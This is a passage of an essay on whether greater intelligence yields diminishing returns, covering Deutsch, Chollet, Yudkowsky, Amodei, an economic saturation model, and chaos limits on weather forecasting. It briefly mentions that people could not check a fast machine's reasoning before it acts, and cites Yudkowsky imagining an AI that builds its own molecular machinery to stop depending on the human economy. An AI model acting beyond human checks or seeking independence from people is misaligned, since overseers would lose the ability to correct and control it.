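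LeCun is right about these functions, but the same limit applies to every mind, including artificial ones. If sixty switches control a lamp and the rule connecting them has no pattern, the only way to represent the rule is to list whether the lamp is on for each setting, which takes about a billion billion entries. That is at least a thousand times the number of connections in a human brain, and with a hundred switches no computer could store the list either. Deutsch claims only that we can understand whatever can be explained, and a rule with no pattern has no explanation, so patternless functions do not count against his claim.

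The efficiency objection is harder to answer. Deutsch replies that tools do the slow parts for us, but a tool can produce a result without producing any understanding of it. He gives an example in the interview with Naval. Suppose someone arranges dominoes so that their falling tests whether a number is prime. An observer who followed every collision could predict that one domino will never fall and still have no idea why. Someone who knows about prime numbers has a short explanation. The example partly supports Deutsch, because it shows that understanding can take far less work than calculating.

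But some explanations may have no short form. In 2016 three mathematicians used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 that can be the sides of a right-angled triangle), and the proof was 200 terabytes long. Reading that much text at normal speed would take about 250,000 years. Deutsch could fairly deny that such a long list of cases explains anything. But an important truth about the brain, for example, might have an explanation that would take us a thousand years to absorb. Nobody knows how common such truths are, but a mind that could absorb one in a year would have an advantage over us that we could not make up by studying harder.

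### Differences of degree

If the ability to explain things were all or nothing, we might expect people to be much more alike than they are. In a 2022 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel told Deutsch that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether these people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage and would need better hardware, but he did not think damage could account for so large a group. He thinks the others have the same hardware as everyone else and differ in what they have learned and what they care about.

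The survey is weaker evidence than it looks. About a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English, and a third were 65 or older. It measured what people could do that day, not what they could ever learn. But teachers see some pupils work hard for years without understanding a subject that others pick up in weeks.

People can all be universal and still differ in intelligence, since two universal computers can differ in speed by a factor of a million. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, the physics teacher Brett Hall argues instead that universality makes everyone equally intelligent. A threshold is also compatible with the differences between a worm, a dog and a chimpanzee. All three could be below it, just as some early number systems could write larger numbers than others but none could write every number. Deutsch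 says that apes copy useful behaviour without understanding what it is for, which would place them below the threshold however clever they are.

These replies could account for almost any observation. When a person fails to understand something, Deutsch can blame a lack of time, interest or the right background ideas, and there is no agreed way to rule all of these out. His account of human differences is therefore easy to vary, which is a flaw by his own standard for good explanations. Humans could still be universal explainers, but ordinary human learning gives his view very little support.

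### Thoughts we could not have

If there were ideas that no human could think, we might never notice that they were missing. The same problem affects the claim that there are only a few basic ways to solve problems. People would be unable to think of another way if none existed, but also if one existed that was beyond human thought.

Hall's partial answer is that a limit on one part of the mind need not limit the whole. We cannot picture a four-dimensional object, but mathematicians describe such objects in symbols, work out their properties and find that this becomes easier with practice. We may also notice the effects of something before we have any idea what causes it. Physicists came to accept quantum theory, which still strikes most people as absurd, after experiments gave results that nobody could explain.

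This answer works when a missing idea would show up as a failed prediction, but not when we already have a mediocre explanation and a better one is beyond us. In that case, like a chimpanzee that isn't puzzled by the tides, we wouldn't notice anything wrong.

Machines could help test Deutsch's view. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed four grandmasters chess positions that the program AlphaZero handled in ways the researchers had not found in human games. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters did better on new positions of the same type. This supports Deutsch a little, because the program had found something new and people could learn it. But chess has simple rules, and the researchers chose ideas that seemed teachable. If a machine made reliable discoveries in medicine but could not teach them to experts after decades of patient effort, that would be strong evidence against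 him.

### A thousand times faster

Deutsch's view still allows for powerful machines. At 1,000 times human speed, a year of thought takes less than nine hours. Hall calculates that such a mind could complete a college course in ten minutes, write a well-researched book in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. His estimate that it could read an average book in one second is too low, because a person needs about five hours to read 80,000 words, and a thousandth of that is nearly twenty seconds. He expected machines to reach this speed ten years after the first human-level AI, assuming that computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, it grows only 32-fold in ten years.

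A thousand copies running at that speed day and night would do as much thinking in a year as over four million people working full time. UNESCO counted nearly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018. Deutsch points out that each running copy needs its own hardware, so the number of copies depends on how much compute their owner can afford. Identical copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. If Hall is right that science needs mavericks, a thousand copies would have to develop different habits and opinions before they could contribute as much as a thousand scientists.

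In subjects that need little besides thought, faster thinking might be enough to produce results that others expect only from a deeper kind of mind. A community working at 1,000 times normal speed could do a century of mathematics in about five weeks. Much of the mathematics of 2000 would have bewildered the mathematicians of 1900, although the people who developed it had the same kind of brain.

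Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to fear AGIs for their potentially better hardware, since the same technology will speed up human thought. But computers speed up the parts of our thinking that we hand over to them, and nobody knows how to make a brain run ten times faster. Until someone does, a person would need nearly three years to retrace one day of reasoning by a machine that thinks a thousand times faster. Even if we could understand every step, we could not check the work before the machine acted on it, unless it gave us a short explanation that we could trust.

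Universality doesn't settle when such machines will arrive either. According to *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a talk summary from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Deutsch thinks AGI is inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it is near. This is because he believes that nobody understands how people create explanations, and that progress in today's AI is therefore not progress towards AGI. Hassabis also thinks brains are general in Turing's sense, but his co-founder Shane Legg said in 2025 that a minimal form of AGI could arrive by 2028.

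The dispute changes few forecasts of how much machines could achieve, at least where thinking is the main limit on work, but it does change what we should expect to happen to people. If Deutsch is right, we could eventually learn whatever machines discover, as students now learn in a year what took mathematicians centuries. The dispute also affects how to forecast progress after machines match us. On his view, their further advantage depends on speed, memory and the number of copies, which people can measure and extrapolate. Someone who expects deeper minds has to allow for a jump that can't be predicted from those measurements.

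## The case that extra intelligence yields less and less

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could still achieve only a little more if something other than thinking limits the work. Some people who expect diminishing returns believe that intelligence itself has an optimum and that humans are already fairly close to it. Others set no limit on intelligence but expect shortages of other things, such as data, laboratory time and machinery, to limit what it can achieve.

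### Chollet's argument from circumstances

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet argued that a mind can do only what its situation allows. A brain suits one body and one kind of life, so he doubted that a human brain placed in an octopus would survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Much like Vinding, Chollet concluded that most human intelligence lies in our civilisation, not in our heads. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and leaving everything else as it was. He thought civilisation as a whole might build a superhuman AI, but that such an AI could not build a mind superior to its own, just as no individual human can.

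He also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He took this to mean that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky replied for MIRI that the average covers every conceivable world, including worlds unlike ours where nothing about the future can be learned from the past.

His example is a coin with an unknown bias. One rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, starts at 50% and adjusts with each toss, so that after M heads and N tails it gives heads a probability of (M+1)/(M+N+2). If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed rule is perfect, but Laplace's rule nearly matches it after a couple of hundred tosses. Laplace's rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. People are more general still, because they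 would notice if a coin alternated between heads and tails, while Laplace's rule would keep giving about 50%. So generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not show that the human level is the highest useful one.

Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, against the claim that intelligence resides mainly in civilisation. Human players had accumulated their knowledge of the game over many generations. AlphaGo Zero used none of their games, learned only by playing against itself, and was far better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake us in the same way at reasoning or scientific research. One possible reason is that the program could play millions of games inside a computer, where the rules settled who had won each one, but a biologist cannot find out what a drug does to a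 liver that way.

In a reply on his blog, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has seldom made anyone influential, and mentions William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he rejects Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear. He thinks it accelerates because scientists use their results to make better tools. Quantum physics helped engineers build computers, and physicists now run simulations on them. Yudkowsky accepts that science has advanced at a roughly steady pace in recent times, which he blames on bureaucracy, but he points out that the world economy has grown exponentially because its growth feeds further growth. He argues that people get around bottlenecks, since otherwise the economy would have run out of wheat in 1200. This is a good argument against the view that bottlenecks always make growth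 linear. It is weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence, because the number of people and machines grew too, and each researcher now contributes less to growth than researchers once did.

Chollet had also written that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same. He would expect progress to speed up perhaps 50-fold. For that to be right, the researchers must now spend at least about 98 of every 100 working days on thinking. Those 98 days would shrink to about two and a half hours, and the other 2 days would remain. He says the researchers would choose smaller experiments to avoid waiting for the computers, but he has no measurement of how much waiting they could avoid.

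### A bound on efficiency

By 2026, AI models were solving open problems in mathematics, but daily life and employment had changed little. Smith writes in Noahpinion that this surprised many people he knows, and that some now suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. Chollet had argued this in a series of posts in March. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote. He compared making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly round. He granted that individual people have not quite reached the bound, and that machines will have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of those advantages from external tools.

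The ratio is learning efficiency, which is how Chollet defined intelligence in 2019. An engine that already turns 90% of its fuel's energy into motion can be redesigned to get at most a ninth more out of each litre, but its owner can still burn a thousand times as much fuel. Similarly, a limit on how much a mind can learn from each example doesn't limit how much it can learn in total, as long as it can get more examples and go through them faster. Chollet's statement is mostly about what should count as intelligence. It supports a forecast of small gains only if his further claim about external tools is true.

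Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply on a programmer's blog, mainly argues against that claim. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only seven or so at a time. Examining every possible pair of those 500 variables, 124,750 in all, would take about three months at one pair a minute without sleep. Examining every group of three, over 20 million in all, would take 39 years at the same rate. Towell argues that protein folding depends on thousands of parts acting on one another at once, and that this is why biologists with notebooks and supercomputers failed at it for decades before AlphaFold succeeded.

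Chollet could answer that AlphaFold is itself an external tool, and that people using it can predict the shapes of proteins very well. But if any machine that outdoes us can be called our tool, it is hard to say what would count against his claim. The claim is clearer if "tools" means computers without AI, as Smith takes it to mean, and protein folding is then a counterexample.

Towell also draws an opposing conclusion from the no free lunch theorem. If no method is best for all problems, no mind can be near the optimum in general, only for some range of problems. For humans, that range would be roughly the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a few companions or planning a few steps with a tool. This is a fair point against the picture of a single ball, though both sides are guessing how well human brains do even within that range.

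Smith had suggested a similar view a year before Chollet, wondering whether people had nearly reached the theoretical maximum in drawing patterns from scarce data and in everyday judgement. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, and perhaps nobody could do much better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise think unavoidable error already limits both people and machines at tasks such as forecasting elections.

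### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, describes human knowledge as sparse facts and reasoning as what fills the gaps between them. In coding and mathematics, the gaps are regular enough for a good reasoner to fill them almost perfectly. Elsewhere, a better reasoner fills the simple gaps sooner but still has no new facts. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a similar argument in 2008. He accused believers in a sudden singularity of "thinkism", the mistaken belief that thought alone solves problems. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done yet.

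Kelly's charge is fair against anyone who imagines a superintelligence curing cancer in an afternoon. It doesn't apply to a machine that runs experiments. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei tries to work out how much sooner such a machine would finish. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. They have no bodies, but they can order materials, control laboratory equipment and give instructions to people. He then lists five things that would still limit them.

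One limit on the returns to intelligence is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals take time to grow, and each experiment often builds on the one before. Ten consecutive three-month experiments take two and a half years, even if the scientist needs only a second to interpret each result.

A second limit is the need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

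Some systems are inherently too complex to predict far ahead. When three bodies such as stars pull on one another by gravity, tiny errors in measuring them usually grow until they ruin the forecast, so even an enormously powerful AI could predict their motion only slightly further ahead than we can.

People impose limits of their own, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, which work well but have had much less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fear.

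Lastly, the laws of physics limit how much computing can fit into a given space, because nothing travels faster than light and erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the laws of physics are absolute limits. Amodei expects the other limits to hold a highly intelligent AI back severely in the short run, but he expects it to find ways around them over time. An obstacle that decides what is possible this year can therefore be unimportant over twenty years. For example, the AI might develop methods that let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. It might also build a larger particle accelerator, or design better clinical trials and persuade a government to allow them.

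For biology, Amodei guesses that such AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or money. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He very much doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some can't begin until others finish.

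His CRISPR example is less clear than he suggests. Part of the delay was for laboratory work, and no experiment confirmed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. A smarter biologist might have thought of that experiment in 1990 but would still have had to run it. Clinical trials support his case better. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and argues that most trials take so long because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit requires a huge study. If smarter researchers found drugs with large effects, trials would get shorter without any change in the law.

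### A model of saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, turn the idea of a limiting input into an economic model. One of them is an AI expert and the other an economist, and they want the two professions to argue about measurable quantities instead of about visions of the future. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work needs a body, a machine or someone's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although they take a lot of thought. Total output is

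Y = [τP^ρ + (1−τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is what the physical sector produces, I is what the intelligence sector produces, and τ is the weight of the physical sector. The exponent ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is negative, they are complements, as a recipe and a cook are. If it lies between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

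With ρ = −1 and τ = 0.5, the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5/P + 0.5/I)

which also describes a simple research project. Suppose each project takes a year, half of it thinking and half of it waiting for cells to grow. P and I are the speeds of the waiting and the thinking, and Y is the number of projects finished per year. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes about 6.6 months instead of 12, and Y rises from 1 to 1.82. At a hundred times the speed it takes just over six months, and Y is 1.98. The six months of waiting remain however fast the thinking gets, so Y never reaches 2.

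Kording and Marinescu call this saturation, and it occurs whenever ρ is negative and P stays fixed. But the height of the ceiling depends strongly on the two parameters. The table shows results from their formula, with P fixed at 1, for the simplified case, their baseline values, and the weakest complementarity they test.

| I | ρ = −1, τ = 0.5 | ρ = −0.67, τ = 0.2 | ρ = −0.1, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
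| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 8.6 | 33 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 11 | nearly 10 million |

In the last column, returns to intelligence still saturate mathematically, but at a level so high that the limit would hardly matter. Knowing that returns saturate therefore tells us little until we know ρ and τ. No one has measured ρ directly. Its baseline value comes from studies of how easily machinery replaces workers in American factories, on the assumption that machinery resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The value of τ was chosen to illustrate a pattern in wages, not estimated from data.

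They also offer evidence that returns to intelligence diminish in practice. Even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, earlier information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to economic growth, although computing power was growing exponentially. Among the top 3% of earners in one study, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Two future Nobel laureates scored too low on IQ tests to enter a long-term study of gifted children in the United States. Workers in Denmark who used AI chatbots saved about 3% of their time, and a survey of American adults in late 2024 put the saving at 1.4% across all workers.

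All of this evidence fits saturation, but most of it fits other explanations equally well. The studies of IQ and earnings compare people only with one another, so MIRI's reply about the smartest chimpanzees applies to them too. The chatbot figures describe early systems in firms that were still learning to use them. The chatbot study cites a report that only 5% of firms had successfully introduced AI tools of their own. Slow adoption would produce the same small numbers even if the eventual returns were large.

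### When machines build machines

P is held fixed because it changes very slowly compared with AI. According to Kording and Marinescu, the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, while the capital that American businesses use grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If both rates lasted ten years, AI would become about a million times cheaper and the stock of capital would grow by 40%.

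But P can grow if some of the output is new machines. In the simplified formula, if I and P both rise tenfold, so does Y, with no diminishing returns. Suppose the economy puts 10% of its output into machinery, 5% of the machinery wears out each year, and machines can do all the physical work. If intelligence only keeps pace with the machinery, Y equals P and both grow by 5% a year. If intelligence is practically unlimited, Y is twice P, so the same 10% buys twice as many machines and growth rises to 15% a year. Output is then about 8 times the original after ten years and about 33 times after twenty, whereas with fixed machinery it could never have doubled.

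So output can grow without limit, but only at a limited rate. More intelligence would not raise the 15% unless it also found ways for machines to build other machines faster. Yudkowsky expects it to find them. In his reply for MIRI, he asks why a mind that could design proteins at will would not build its own molecular machinery and stop depending on the human economy. Physics seems to allow this, since bacteria copy themselves, some in under an hour. But no engineer has designed anything comparable from scratch, and learning how would take experiments of the kind Amodei describes.

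The assumption that machines can do all the physical work matters too. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline, workers and machinery are complements in the physical sector. Under their formula, once AI does all the intelligence tasks and everyone works in the physical sector, unlimited machinery can raise physical output only a little less than fivefold. Robots that replaced the workers would remove that limit. They doubt this will happen quickly, because the average price of an industrial robot fell only from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, and the decline is slowing. They say wages would fall to zero if machines could do everything, but they consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments may regulate them.

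### Wages and output

In Kording and Marinescu's simulation, which holds the amounts of AI and machinery fixed, output always rises as automation spreads, but wages rise and then fall. At first, AI makes everyone's work more productive. Later, the people it has displaced crowd into physical jobs, leaving less machinery for each worker. Doubling the stock of machinery makes the early gains larger and raises the peak in wages. They therefore suggest that governments subsidise physical investment and slow automation enough for that investment to catch up.

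Wages follow a different path if the amount of AI also grows. In one simulation, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and its quantity doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off. If AI doubles only every two years, they rise more slowly but still don't fall. A third simulation has the same slower growth but treats intelligence and physical work as substitutes (ρ = 0.25). Wages drop before automation is complete, but afterwards they can grow without limit because intelligence no longer saturates.

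The more easily online services can replace physical goods and personal contact, the more the economy gains from AI, but the worse the transition is for workers. The authors expect AI to bring a large but bounded change, and they say their findings contradict the idea of a singularity. Their model supports the weaker conclusion that intelligence alone cannot produce unlimited output if physical work stays scarce and hard to replace. Many who expect explosive growth would accept that but disagree about how long physical work will stay scarce.

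### Copies and data

Smith accepts that individual intelligence may reach its limit near the human level, but thinks AI could transform the economy anyway. His first reason, given in Noahpinion, is that AI can be copied. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, while anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more AI systems. He compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city on Earth. A reader objected that societies stop building physical capital when more of it isn't worth the cost. Smith agreed in a reply there, and said this was why he expected more capital per worker in the long run, not infinite output. He said people once worked with only a few tools each, and in future each person would have an army of intelligent machines.

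In Kording and Marinescu's terms, copies of an AI system add to I, so by themselves they would reach the same limit as a cleverer system. Smith's argument also depends on robots, which add to P. He thinks better batteries will help robots spread, and he notes that a robot doesn't have to carry the computer that controls it, so a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

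His other reason is that computers can handle far more detail than people. Chinese companies refine rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate from one another, more cheaply than anyone else. They have spent four decades collecting small, unwritten tricks like those at Zeiss. Smith imagines an American refinery that puts sensors throughout the plant and gives its workers smart glasses to record what they do. An AI system no cleverer than a good engineer could go through the recordings and suggest small changes, and the refinery would try them and keep those that worked.

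Smith asks what would happen if companies could improve their processes five times faster than today. At that rate, the American refinery would need eight years to learn what took its Chinese competitors forty. But each trial would still take as long as the chemistry requires. The refinery could therefore get the full fivefold gain only if trials that can't be sped up or run in parallel took no more than eight of those forty years, and engineers spent the rest working out what to try next.

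## Why more computing cannot predict the weather months ahead

Amodei's list of limits on a highly intelligent AI includes systems too complex to predict far ahead. The atmosphere is the best-studied example. Meteorologists estimate that better data or faster computers would extend forecasts by surprisingly few days.

### How Lorenz found chaos

In the early 1960s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to repeat part of a computer simulation of the weather. He typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which showed only three decimal places. According to Plus Magazine, he entered 0.506 where the computer had used 0.506127, and this difference of less than 0.1% led to completely different results.

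In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) found the same behaviour in only three equations, which describe a layer of fluid heated from below. Nothing in the equations is random, so the present state fixes the future. But the motion never settles down or repeats, and two starting states that are too similar to tell apart eventually lead to very different outcomes. Scientists now call such systems chaotic.

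Lorenz illustrated the instability with a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. If the number is below one half, double it. If it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Starting from 0.31, the rule gives 0.62, 0.76, 0.48 and so on, and reaches 0.64 after eight steps. Starting from 0.311, it reaches 0.384 after eight steps. The gap doubles at every step, from 0.001 to 0.256, even though anyone can apply the rule without error.

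Lorenz also had an argument that doesn't depend on any particular equations. Suppose the weather returns to a state that no instrument could distinguish from an earlier one, but then develops differently. A forecaster who used the same method both times would make the same forecast and be wrong at least once. Lorenz concluded that no method can predict the sufficiently distant future unless we know the present exactly. He could not say how distant that was for the real atmosphere, and thought it might be "a few days or a few centuries". Lorenz (1975) later explained that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't determine how fast.

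### The price of a longer forecast

A short calculation shows how the length of a forecast depends on the data. Let δ be the error in the starting data, λ the rate at which errors grow, and Δ the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. While errors are small, they grow exponentially, so after a time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast stops being useful at the time T when this equals Δ:

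δe^(λT) = Δ, so T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. Measurements ten times as accurate then add 6.6 days to the forecast, and measurements a hundred times as accurate add 13.3. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call the returns logarithmic, because each extra 6.6 days requires another tenfold improvement in accuracy.

By this formula, if forecasts now work for 10 days, a 60-day forecast would need starting data about 34 million times as accurate, and a 90-day forecast about a trillion times. For the 60-day forecast, a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree would have to be accurate to three billionths of a degree, and forecasters would need such readings throughout the atmosphere.

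AI Impacts, a research group, does a similar calculation for a simplified game of pinball. Three round discs, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand 5 cm apart, and a ball bounces between them without friction. Imagine two balls approaching a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different points, so they bounce off in slightly different directions and drift apart on the way to the next disc. With R for the radius of a disc and L for the distance between discs, each bounce multiplies the gap by at least

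2L/R = (2 × 5)/2 = 5

If the ball's starting position is wrong by the width of an atom, one ten-billionth of a metre, the error grows 244 million times in 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that should hit the middle of one could miss it. The geometry is easy, but even a superintelligence could not predict further ahead without knowing the starting position more precisely.

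AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the finest precision that quantum physics allows. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle by itself would allow much finer precision. But this hardly affects the conclusion, because knowing the starting position a million times more precisely extends the prediction by only eight or nine bounces.

### Small eddies and a finite limit

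In the pinball game and in Lorenz's three equations, more accurate starting data always allow a longer forecast, even if the extra accuracy is hard to get. In 1969 Lorenz proposed that this is not true of the atmosphere. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains many smaller eddies. Errors in the small eddies grow faster than errors in the large ones and spread to larger and larger ones. If they spread fast enough, there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast, however small the starting error.

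To see how, suppose an error takes about as long to spread from one size of eddy to the next as an eddy takes to turn over once. In the standard theory of turbulence, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1941, the wind speed around an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The turnover time is size divided by speed, so it is proportional to size to the power 2/3. Halving the size therefore multiplies the delay by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest eddies delay the error by one unit of time, the total delay for an error that starts in infinitely small eddies is

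1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

With a first delay of five days, the forecast would fail after about 13.5 days, even if we perfectly measured everything except the smallest eddies. In Lorenz's own model, forecasts failed after about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

Palmer (2024), a climate physicist at Oxford, argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that Lorenz meant this finite limit when he asked in a 1972 talk whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Lorenz's three equations from 1963 cannot answer that question, because they do not describe how motions of different sizes affect one another. Palmer adds that nobody has proved the limit exists for the full equations of fluid motion. Proving it is related to an unsolved problem for which the Clay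 Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize.

The argument also depends on how wind speed changes with eddy size. If speed were proportional to size, eddies of every size would take equally long to turn over. Each halving of eddy size would then add the same delay, and the total delay would have no limit. This is roughly what theory predicts for flow confined to two dimensions. *On the predictability of flows with many scales* (Snyder, 2004) explains that models of turbulence suggest a built-in limit to predictability in three dimensions but not in two.

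Large weather systems are much wider than they are deep, so they behave more like two-dimensional flow. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that Lorenz assumed the three-dimensional pattern of wind energy at sizes where theory and observation favour the two-dimensional one. However, airliner measurements published in the 1980s showed the three-dimensional pattern at sizes below a few hundred kilometres. That is enough to put a finite limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because an error could grow to that size in a finite time and would then ruin the rest of the forecast in a finite time.

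*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, not to Lorenz's 1969 model. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early simulation of the atmosphere. The paper also cites Bo-Wen Shen and colleagues, who argue that Lorenz's model cannot give a reliable limit in days because it has no friction and leaves out the temperature contrasts that drive storms. Lorenz later accepted this criticism.

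Better simulations still give similar numbers. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny errors grow quickly where there are thunderstorms and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks. In other detailed simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

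Errors in the smallest eddies may not yet be the main limit on forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and found that most of the starting error was already in the largest patterns. They suggest that such errors often limit regional forecasts before errors from small eddies can spread to larger scales. If so, better measurements of large patterns would still help, and the limit from small eddies would become important only after those measurements improved.

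### What computing can and cannot fix

Forecasts go wrong because of the starting data, the model and the computation. Computing can remove only the last of these completely.

| Source of error | Example | Effect of more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Few measurements over a remote ocean | Makes better use of the measurements, but adds none |
| Model | A rough formula for how clouds form | Allows direct simulation of larger clouds, but does not correct mistaken physics |
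| Computation | Rounding, or treating the air in a 10 km box as uniform | Makes the error as small as anyone will pay for |

Palmer asks how much further ahead a model with smaller boxes could forecast if observations were perfect. He supposes that a model with 10 km boxes can forecast storm systems seven days ahead, and that each halving of the boxes' width adds half as much time as the previous halving. Halving the width takes about eight times the computing, because the model needs four times as many boxes to cover the Earth and time steps half as long. The table adds these computing requirements to his example and repeats the calculation with the factor of 0.63.

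| Width of box | Computing | Forecast, factor 0.5 | Forecast, factor 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 5 km | 8 | 10.5 days | 11.4 days |
| 2.5 km | 64 | 12.3 days | 14.2 days |
| 1.25 km | 512 | 13.1 days | 15.9 days |
| Infinitely small | Unlimited | 14 days | 18.9 days |

Under these assumptions, forecasters could not predict the weather three weeks ahead even with unlimited computing. The gains in the first few rows are much larger than forecasters would get in practice, because real observations are far from perfect.

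Weather forecasts have improved steadily but slowly. In 2015 Peter Bauer and colleagues reported in *Nature* that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Heninger and Johnson guess that progress looks linear because computing power grew exponentially while the problem became exponentially harder. Their guess fits the formula for T, since cutting the error by a constant factor each decade adds the same number of days each time.

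Neil Thompson and colleagues have tried to measure how much computing contributed to better forecasts, but better use of observations also helped. In the early 1980s, forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere were clearly worse than those for the Northern, even though the computers and the laws of physics were the same, because so much of the south is ocean with few weather stations. The difference had almost disappeared by the early 2000s, mainly because forecasters had learned to make good use of satellite measurements.

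In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes by up to five days, to about 15 days. At one day per decade, gaining five days would take about 50 years. If a tenfold cut in starting errors adds five days, errors double about every day and a half, somewhat faster than in the example above.

### Forecasts from machine learning

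Until recently, weather services calculated their main forecasts from the equations of physics. Machine-learning models instead learn from about 40 years of past weather. In training, a model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce the error. To forecast ten days ahead, the model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

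Many experts had doubted that forecasting from data could work. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, cite an estimate that it would take 10^30 years of records. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched today and see what happened next, but people mistook it for a limit on all forecasting from data. Neural networks don't need to find a matching day, because they can learn general patterns of change and apply what they learn in one region to another.

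In 2023 GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, beat the best physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). GenCast, a later DeepMind model that produces many possible forecasts at once, beat the leading physics-based system of that type on 97% of 1,320 measures. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs that system, began using its own machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside it and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

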